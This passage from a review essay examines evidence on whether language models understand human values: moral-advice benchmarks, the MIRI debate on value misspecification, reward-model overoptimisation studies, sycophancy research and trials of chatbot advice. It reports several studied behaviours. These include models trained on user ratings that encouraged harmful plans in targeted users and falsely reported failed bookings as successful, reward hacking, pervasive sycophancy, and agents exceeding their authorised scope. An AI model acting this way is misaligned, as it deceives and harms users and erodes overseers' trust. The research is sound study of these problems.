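This is strong evidence against the idea that models have never picked up the values at stake. However, the small LLaMA models did nearly as well as the large ones, and one of them beat Gemini. Across all seven models tested, the large ones scored about 3 points higher on lists and about 15 points higher on open answers. Either listing moral considerations is easy, or a long list of general points will match most criteria whoever writes it. Either way, a high list score shows that a model has the relevant concepts but does little to distinguish good advisers from poor ones. Zhu and Lazar treat listing considerations and organising them into a sound answer as different abilities.

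They also attribute some of the low essay scores to the criteria the philosophers wrote. By their count, 44 per cent of these criteria broke the benchmark's rule about generality, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

Zhu and Lazar's claim that models identify more considerations than philosophers is weaker. On 100 dilemmas, 11 models produced 5,748 points that were missing from the philosophers' lists and missed 2,542 points that the philosophers had made, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. GPT-5.4 helped decide which points counted as unique, and its own lists had the highest ratio, 4.44 to 1. A separate measure of similarity in wording had to agree with each of its decisions, which reduces the risk of bias towards its own lists but doesn't remove it. The extra points are also not necessarily good ones, and Zhu and Lazar say that moral reasoning isn't a matter of naming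 as many considerations as possible.

### Answers that change for the wrong reasons

Someone who understands a value should apply it the same way when only the wording changes. Models often fail this test. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models showed a yes–no bias that people did not share. For example, a model that leans towards "no" may advise a woman against telling her friend about an affair and also against keeping quiet about it. The models also preferred doing nothing over acting, as people do, but more strongly. One of the researchers, Maier, warned that compelling advice is not necessarily sound.

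Zhu and Lazar, who are optimistic about models' moral reasoning, report several more such findings. In one 2026 study, irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) claims that models give way on moral questions whether or not they should. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) describes how a model can base the right verdict on a wrong reading of the people involved.

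Models from the same company can also give conflicting advice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) compares advice from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, on two classic dilemmas, posed 1,000 times each. In the first, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. o1-mini advised pulling the lever 99.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o advised pulling it 41.5 per cent of the time and advised against it 30.7 per cent, so two people who asked GPT-4o would have received opposite advice in about a quarter of cases. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. GPT-4o never recommended pushing him, while o1-mini did so 40.1 per cent of the time.

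Some of this variation is tolerable. The kidney studies found that people also waver when a choice is close, and the trolley problem divides people. A shift caused by replacing "should I tell her?" with "should I keep quiet?" is harder to excuse, since almost nobody would defend it on reflection.

### Whose values the models have learned

A model's understanding of human values might be good for one society and poor for another. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' judgements depend on the language of the question and fit people's views well in some languages and poorly in others. Two users with the same problem may therefore get advice of different quality because they wrote in different languages.

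Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, such as care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Models differed from each other and from a nationally representative sample of people, and the more capable models differed more. This can be true even though larger models match the players of the car game more closely. Many choices in the game have an obvious favourite, such as people over pets, and a better model will pick it more reliably. The questionnaire measures how much weight a model gives to concerns like loyalty or authority, on which societies and individuals differ more. A monk's answers would also be far from the national average, even if he knew exactly what his neighbours would say. Kirgis's result is therefore better evidence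 that models express skewed values than that they don't know what other people value.

The same distinction applies to minority views. Zhu and Lazar cite work from 2026 that found a gap between the range of values people express and the range models express. If three quarters of people hold a view, a model that always gives the majority's answer will score 75 per cent but be wrong about everyone who disagrees. To find out whether a model understands people in the minority, researchers would have to test its predictions of what particular people think and report the results for each group separately.

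Tests of this kind are also poor at detecting whether models keep up as values change. Players began answering the car game's questions in 2016. If opinion has moved since then, a model that has followed the change will score worse than one that has not.

### The trouble with the yardstick

The research on aligning models with human values has a similar weakness. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 frequently cited papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79 per cent did not define values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 per cent did not specify which group of people held them. Only 29 papers reported how many people had rated the models' answers, and the number was usually below 100.

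Some of the studies set their criteria without human input, using other language models or simulated people instead. The reasons given included the cost and slowness of human raters and doubts about whether people report their own preferences reliably. These difficulties are real, but leaving people out makes the evidence circular. If one model writes the criteria and another applies them to a third, a high score shows only that the models agree. The studies of advice and of the car game avoid this problem by comparing models with people. MoReBench avoids it only partly, because philosophers wrote its criteria but a language model applies them.

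The review's numbers need to be read with some care. It started from papers that cite four influential works on training models to fit human preferences, so it was bound to find many that rely on preferences. It reports that 53 per cent of the papers treat values as fixed, but pairs of annotators agreed on that question only 51 per cent of the time. It puts average agreement at around 85 per cent, but the 15 figures in its table average about 70 per cent. The finding that most papers leave values undefined is more secure, with 75 per cent agreement, and others can easily check which papers omit the number of raters.

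### Did language models refute the older warnings?

Many warnings about misread values predate language models that could hold a conversation. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), a man in a wheelchair has a device that can bring about any outcome he specifies, and his mother is inside a burning building. The device does not accept English, so he tells it to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains an entire human morality.

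A present-day chatbot would know that the man wanted his mother alive. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that this should change minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. His claim concerns what he calls value identification, which means producing an explicit function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He does not accuse MIRI of predicting that an advanced AI would fail to understand people. A machine could understand human values without supplying such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4, however, gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually does what its users mean. Barnett infers that designers will soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good and use its answer as an adequate measure of human value.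 He accepts that this would not make any system care about the measure.

Several older texts support his reading. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. An older MIRI paper, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argues at length that human values are complex and difficult to specify.

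Yudkowsky rejects this reading. In a note added to his essay in May 2024, he writes that the story isn't about an AI and that he never thought a superintelligence would find human values hard to predict. He says their complexity matters because designers must get a superintelligence to want something that complex. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda supports him. It warns that building a system clever enough to work out its intended goals is not sufficient, and compares such a system to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and go on using contraception. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, titled an essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Barnett replies that Bensinger's genie is dangerous because it follows too faithfully the function its programmers gave it, so mistakes in that function are part of the danger.

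Both sides can quote the record because MIRI's researchers expected trouble with both parts of the older argument, specifying the right goal and getting a system to pursue it. As a partial answer to the first problem, the 2017 agenda says that systems might learn values from data, much as they learn to recognise cats. It did not predict how early this would happen. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become this good at language before it could match people at science.

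The tests partly support Barnett. Models judge everyday dilemmas about as well as an ordinary person does, and people can consult them. But his definition also requires a function that a powerful system can safely optimise, and no test described here examines that. The proofs about fragile value showed that an optimiser seeks out the places where a function is wrong, however rare they are. If a model's verdict depends on whether a question is worded with "tell" or "keep quiet", the model makes errors of the kind an optimiser could find.

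Understanding could still help with the second part of the problem. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that models acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in development, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that these concepts will shape what the models are motivated to do. This weakens the comparison with contraception, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that natural selection could have turned into a motive. A developer can describe the goal using concepts the model already has, though nobody can yet confirm that the model has adopted it.

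### Knowing and acting

Barnett later restated his case in terms of behaviour. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, and do not pursue them to a literal extreme as the older thought experiments imagined. That is a fair description of most conversations. In August 2026, however, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that some agents tested that year had gone well beyond the scope their developers had authorised.

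Such incidents fit Yudkowsky's position better than the idea that models are too ignorant to know what people want, but they don't establish his position. An agent may have misjudged what its instructions allowed, or it may have known the limit and crossed it because the task rewarded that. A fairly simple test could separate these explanations. Researchers could ask an agent whether a step would be acceptable, then give it a simulated task in which that step improves its score, and count how often it takes a step it has already called wrong.

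## Experiments that train models on incomplete measures of what people want

A language model can explain what people value and still learn in training to pursue something else. Researchers study how this happens by deliberately training a model on an incomplete measure of quality. As training goes on, they score the model's answers on both that measure and a fuller one, which they treat as the truth. Overoptimisation appears when the score on the incomplete measure keeps rising while the score on the fuller one falls.

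Ideally the fuller measure would be the considered judgement of many people, but asking them about every answer at every stage of training costs too much, so most of these experiments use another, larger model instead.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which they called the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy using either reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, or best-of-*n* sampling. In best-of-*n* sampling, they leave the language model unchanged, generate *n* answers with it, and keep the one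 the proxy scores highest.

With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gain in gold score, *R*, followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

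Here α describes how fast quality improves early on, and β how strongly the improvement reverses. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it also fit well when they later tested it on runs with up to 60,000.

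These curves look much like the one for the four-attribute feed, but the cause is slightly different. The proxies had learned the gold model's judgements imperfectly, but no value had been removed from them. Gao and colleagues attribute the result mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. In other experiments, they had seen models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

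Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell less, and training the proxies on more labels also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model did no more than stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The larger of the two language models they tested did not overoptimise more than the smaller one.

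The experiment supports the second link by showing that a gap in the measure can affect a model's behaviour. It provides little evidence for the third, because a fall in the gold model's score does not show that anyone was harmed. Gao and colleagues also point out that the set-up does not capture differences between people's labels and what those people want. If someone rewarded an answer that only looked right, that label would mislead the gold model too.

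### More data and newer judges

Later work has repeated the design with larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of labelled comparisons, *M*. As *M* grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak of the curve rose roughly in line with the square root of log *M*. On such a curve, half of that rise comes from the first 10,000 comparisons or so, and the rest takes nearly 290,000 more. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

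They also prove, for a simplified model, that the gain in true quality can be at most

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, *K* is the permitted divergence from the original model, and *p* is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, the limited data become the constraint, and moving further from the original model risks overoptimisation. A developer with ten times as much data should therefore allow only a little more optimisation. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with human preferences or by training the language model itself, since their experiments selected or reweighted answers it had already written.

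Older reward models produce a number, while newer generative ones are language models that read two answers and write which is better, sometimes after reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used both reasoning judges and judges that answer immediately to train models to write stories. Their gold model was trained on Reddit users' votes on stories, and it agreed with votes it had not seen 79 per cent of the time.

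On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the models trained with answer-only judges peaked higher in the gold model's ratings. In one run with a reasoning judge, the model's Elo rating climbed to 803 and then dropped to 501. On the usual scale, a gap that large means the better version would win about 85 per cent of comparisons with the worse one. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how well it withstands optimisation, as the proofs by Cross and colleagues would suggest.

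This does not show that reasoning makes judges worse, because the reasoning and answer-only judges were also trained differently. When a different model compared 80 pairs of the resulting stories, it chose the answer-only version 42 times, which is close to half. Two other results are more encouraging. Training with larger judges generally produced better writers, and in a separate test the weakest restraint on optimisation gave the highest gold rating, so these runs had not reached the point where loosening the restraint did harm.

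Stories could get a high gold rating even when they lacked variety. In one set-up, 94 per cent of the stories from the answer-only run's peak began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect repetition across the whole set. The measure omitted variety, much as in Yudkowsky's example of boredom, although the harm here was limited to dull fiction.

Wang and colleagues report similar declines even under direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices without first building a separate reward model. They also report that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, though each round helps less than the one before.

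### Whether people reward agreement

All these experiments treat the gold model as right by definition. If people themselves favour answers that agree with them, a reward model that copied their judgements perfectly would still encourage sycophancy.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

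P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ)).

For each feature, φᵢ is +1 if A has more of it, −1 if B has more and 0 if there is no difference, and αᵢ is the weight people seem to give it. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices it was not trained on, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response people preferred. The effects were small, though, with no single feature shifting a 50% chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. Their choices therefore favoured both agreement and truth, and a model could learn to sacrifice one only where the two conflicted.

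Agreeing with a user is often right, so a preference for agreement is not necessarily a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore also classified users' claims by whether they were valid. They examined the same Anthropic dataset, Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and Community Alignment, which covers raters in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

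| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The first column supports Sharma and colleagues' finding, but the other two qualify it. In the Anthropic data, people favoured agreement most when it was deserved, and Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred correction on invalid moral claims. The Chatbot Arena results are worrying because voters there clearly favoured answers that endorsed such claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't teach flattery in general, and that the effect depends on who rates the answers, what they see and what instructions they are given. They add that even deserved agreement could teach a model that agreeing is rewarded whether or not the user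 is right. They did not train models on these data, so they could not test this.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

A slight tilt towards agreement in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how this happens in an idealised version of RLHF. Optimisation multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*b* × *r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *b* is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Sycophancy rises when agreement is positively correlated with this multiplier across the original model's answers, and falls when the correlation is negative.

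Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 20 per cent of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and the reward is 1 point higher for endorsing it. Endorsements rise to 40 per cent when *b* is 1 and to 83 per cent when *b* is 3. If the reward is instead 1 point higher for correcting the claim, endorsements fall to 8 per cent when *b* is 1. If the model never endorses the claim to begin with, the rate stays at zero in both cases.

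Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user hints at or insists on a wrong answer, and used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

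When Sharma and colleagues optimised against the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, best-of-*n* sampling reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

Shapira and colleagues regard their analysis as support for replacing human raters with AI judges, but an AI judge also needs a definition of what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 good qualities, such as empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained a small Llama model (3 billion parameters) on rules that either emphasised each quality or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the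 rules emphasising the qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposite rules and 37.9 per cent for those trained under a neutral judge.

The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce it. Among 20 qualities picked at random, some showed the effect and others showed the reverse. Still, the experiment shows that adding a missing value to the measure can make matters worse if the wording reduces that value to something simpler.

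### Training on users' ratings

Paid raters usually judge conversations in which they have nothing at stake. A company can instead train its chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free and reflect what each user likes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how this kind of training could affect a model's behavior, five months before the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

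The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model its developers had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. In most settings, the model had almost always behaved well before this training.

The model began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use, theft or violence when users said they were tempted. As a booking assistant, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to try something dangerous, it left out the drawbacks and made the users more likely to go ahead. It also agreed strongly with extreme political opinions.

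These results depended on simulated users who rewarded such replies, so the researchers then made only a small minority of users do so. Even when that minority was 2 per cent of users in the therapy setting, the model learned to identify them from the background information it had about each person. It encouraged their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly. This would barely change an average over all users, and standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between that model and the original.

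The experiment distinguishes unusually well between what the model knew and what training rewarded. The model still behaved well with the other 98 per cent of users, which shows that it had not forgotten what good advice looks like. The ratings left out users' longer-term interests, and training removed the good conduct only where it earned worse ratings. When the researchers let a trained model reason in writing before it replied, it almost never decided against the harmful advice, and it nearly always justified that advice as good for the user.

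Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed success. Adding ordinary safety examples, even up to three quarters of the training data, improved scores on the standard tests but made little difference to the harmful behavior. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the false claims, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter caught less often.

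It is unclear how far these results apply to real products. The simulated users were cruder than real people, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. The main model was small by current standards, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. Training over conversations of up to ten steps did not make the harm clearly worse, as theories of long-term manipulation might suggest it would, but the researchers attribute this to unstable training. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which used human annotators and found that RLHF led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions. That study makes the mechanism more credible, but not the specific finding about drug advice.

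### What happens when the measure improves

Sharma and colleagues tested the fourth link with 266 common misconceptions, changing only the measure used to select replies. They instructed a model to agree convincingly with each misconception, collected 4,096 replies, and used a reward model to select the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 selected a sycophantic reply about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal scorer that always preferred truthful replies. Both selected from the same replies, so the difference comes entirely from the measure. The remaining 25 per cent were cases where the model had written no truthful reply to select.

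Developers don't have an ideal scorer, but there are partial substitutes. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to each conversation before scoring it, which reduced sycophancy more than the ordinary reward model did. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would hold endorsements at 20 per cent. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in endorsements while changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not test their version, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty needs a reliable way of detecting agreement, and a model under strong optimisation may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

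Giving a model more information about its user can backfire. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of a fictional user before that user's message and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates on the same questions ranged from 0.2 to 47.9 per cent. Differences that large suggest that developers can train most of this behaviour away, though the comparison doesn't show which of their methods reduced it.

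## Experiments on people who take advice from chatbots

Training on people's ratings can teach a chatbot to flatter, but flattery does harm only if it changes what users think or do. To test whether it does, researchers randomly assign people to chatbots that behave differently and compare the groups afterwards. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side, then ran three such experiments with 2,405 Americans (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*).

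### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. They added 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong. They also used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

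Another language model labelled each reply to the advice requests and the harmful acts. The endorsement rate is the share of replies that explicitly approve of the user's action, after excluding those that neither explicitly approve nor disapprove.

The paper's abstract reports that models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* accordingly described a chatbot as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm a user's view. The figure is a difference in percentage points. In a preprint with the same title as the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that, for the advice requests, the rate was 39.1 per cent for people and between 77.2 and 94.3 per cent for the models, with an average of 87.4 per cent. The gap is about 48 points, so the models' rate was more than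 twice the human rate.

Most replies to the advice requests neither approved nor disapproved explicitly. Counting all of them gives a less dramatic but more informative picture.

| Reply to a request for advice | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly approves | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly disapproves | 19% | 3% |
| Neither, or only by implication | 68% | 72% |

Models approved about twice as often as people, but the larger difference is that they hardly ever told anyone they were wrong.

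The models sided with the author in 51 per cent of the forum posts. The forum's own figure is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had not sided with the author. A model that answered at random would side with the author 50 per cent of the time, so this figure alone is not enough to distinguish flattery from poor judgement. The scarcity of disapproval in the table is better evidence of flattery.

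For harmful acts, the average endorsement rate was 47 per cent, ranging from 22 per cent for a Qwen model to 71 per cent for DeepSeek's. GPT-5's rate was 57 per cent, but 92 per cent of its replies took no explicit position, so it openly approved of only about 4 per cent of the statements. Many of the statements were single sentences cut from longer posts, such as "I get a little drunk before I see her, I have to," and it may be sensible not to judge such a sentence. The tests ran between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

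### What one conversation does

In two of the three experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves as the author of one of four forum posts. The forum had judged all four authors to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took the author's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

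The table shows how much higher or lower the flattered group's ratings were. Most scales ran from 1 to 7, but the trust scales ran from 0 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
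| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair combines how strongly participants agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. For people's own conflicts, it dropped by about 10 per cent, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of a point.

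A warm, chatty style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did believing that a human had written the reply. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling replies "written by AI" would therefore probably not protect users.

People also had trouble recognising flattery. In the preprint's analysis of what participants wrote about their conversations, 7 per cent of the flattered group described the chatbot as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent of the other group. Stanford (2026) gives an example of approval that sounds impartial. When a user admitted deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

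### Approval and what it leaves out

These experiments are relevant to complexity of value because they measure several things people care about after the same conversation. A company can easily collect the measures in the last four rows of the table by asking for a rating when the conversation ends and counting how many users come back. All four favour the flattering chatbot. But people who talked to that chatbot were less willing to repair a relationship, and no company routinely asks users about that. A developer who chose between the two chatbots by user ratings would choose the one that left people less inclined to apologise, without intending to harm their friendships.

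Honesty and personal growth are even harder to measure. Growth may take months to show, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure it. An apology is not good in itself, since some people apologise too readily, and a person may rightly care more about self-respect than about keeping a particular friend. The experiments show that approval is a poor proxy for at least one other value, but not that being more willing to apologise is always better.

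Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared what people say they want with what they choose. They asked 228 people how important various kinds of support would be, either from an AI or from somebody close to them. Understanding and praise mattered much more from friends and family than from an AI, while practical advice mattered about equally from both. Another 500 people then tried three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. The flattering one was the first choice of 54.6 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

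These choices show a preference, but people made them after only three exchanges with each chatbot, before they had acted on the advice or learned how the other person in the story saw things. To learn whether people would stand by their choices, researchers would need to ask again later, after telling them each chatbot's instructions. Also, 45 per cent preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them, so a company that built only for the majority would serve many of its users badly.

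### A comparison with condemnation

When participants discussed their own conflicts, Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that flattered them with one that always treated their conduct as unjustified. But the researchers had deliberately sought ambiguous conflicts, in which reasonable people could support either side. No forum had ruled against these participants, and some of them were presumably right. A person who has done nothing wrong is worse off if a chatbot's condemnation makes her more willing to apologise. The 1.03-point difference is between two biased chatbots, so it does not show how far each one moved people.

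Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. This is a real difficulty, but the experiment still does not quite test the fourth link, because neither chatbot is a version with the gap closed. A better comparison would be with a chatbot that agreed with users when they were right and disagreed when they were wrong.

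The imagined conflicts avoid part of this problem, because the forum had judged the original posters to be in the wrong. But the forum's votes are a rough standard of right and wrong, because its members share the norms of one mostly American community and hear only one side of each story. Cheng and colleagues found similar levels of sycophancy when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead, so the result depends less on one forum, but no less on American norms.

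In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which covers two studies with 210 participants in total, experts ranked advice from language models above top-voted Reddit advice overall, as well as for effectiveness and warmth. Flattery could explain some of the warmth, but the result is evidence against treating every departure from Reddit's opinion as a fault, because advice that is too lenient about a quarrel can still be more useful than the top-voted reply.

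### Three weeks with a neutral comparison

Ibrahim and colleagues added the missing neutral group. In their main trial, they assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. To make the neutral chatbot, the researchers had a language model draft each reply and then remove any affirming language.

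Only one of the four main outcomes differed significantly between the flattering and neutral groups. People who used the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family, and the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They did not become less humble about their own opinions, rate themselves more highly against the average person or feel less understood by other people.

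The flattered group was also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the flattered one would be less satisfied about 56 per cent of the time. The researchers had listed this measure in advance only as exploratory, so the result needs replication. They detected no change in the time people spent with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends.

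They also tested whether a single conversation about a conflict makes people think worse of the other person. Among 1,099 people, those who talked to the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at considering that person's point of view. This suggests that the condemning chatbot produced some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, but it does not refute them, because blaming someone else is not the same as feeling in the right.

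Ibrahim and colleagues found these small effects even though they chose topics that should have favoured larger ones, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could be harmful. But the study lasted only three weeks, and the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, which may have limited the effects. They argue that small individual effects could add up across hundreds of millions of users. That would be true if the effects lasted, but the researchers do not yet know whether they grow, level off or fade.

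### From intentions to conduct

Willingness to apologise is an intention, and people often fail to act on their intentions. Cheng and colleagues came closest to observing behaviour when they had participants write letters to the other person in the imagined conflicts. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the flattering one. But the recipients were fictional, and writing to them is much easier than contacting an estranged relative. The instructions also asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong.

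There is better evidence that people act on chatbots' advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had members of a representative British sample of 2,302 people discuss health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three quarters of those who had the discussion later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* adds that the researchers followed up two weeks later and that the rate was still 60 per cent for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. People may exaggerate when reporting their own behaviour, but these results make it less plausible that advice changes only opinions.

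Luettgau and colleagues found that the advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. This weakens any claim that ordinary chatbot advice does widespread harm or good within weeks. However, the advice could have helped some people and hurt others without changing the average, and a general measure of well-being might miss a damaged friendship.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was bad. This tendency offers some protection against crude errors but less against flattery, because a flattering reply can give a sensible reason for what the user already wanted to do.

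### Loneliness and dependence

Some writers worry that people will come to depend on chatbots for company as well as advice. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the person chose.

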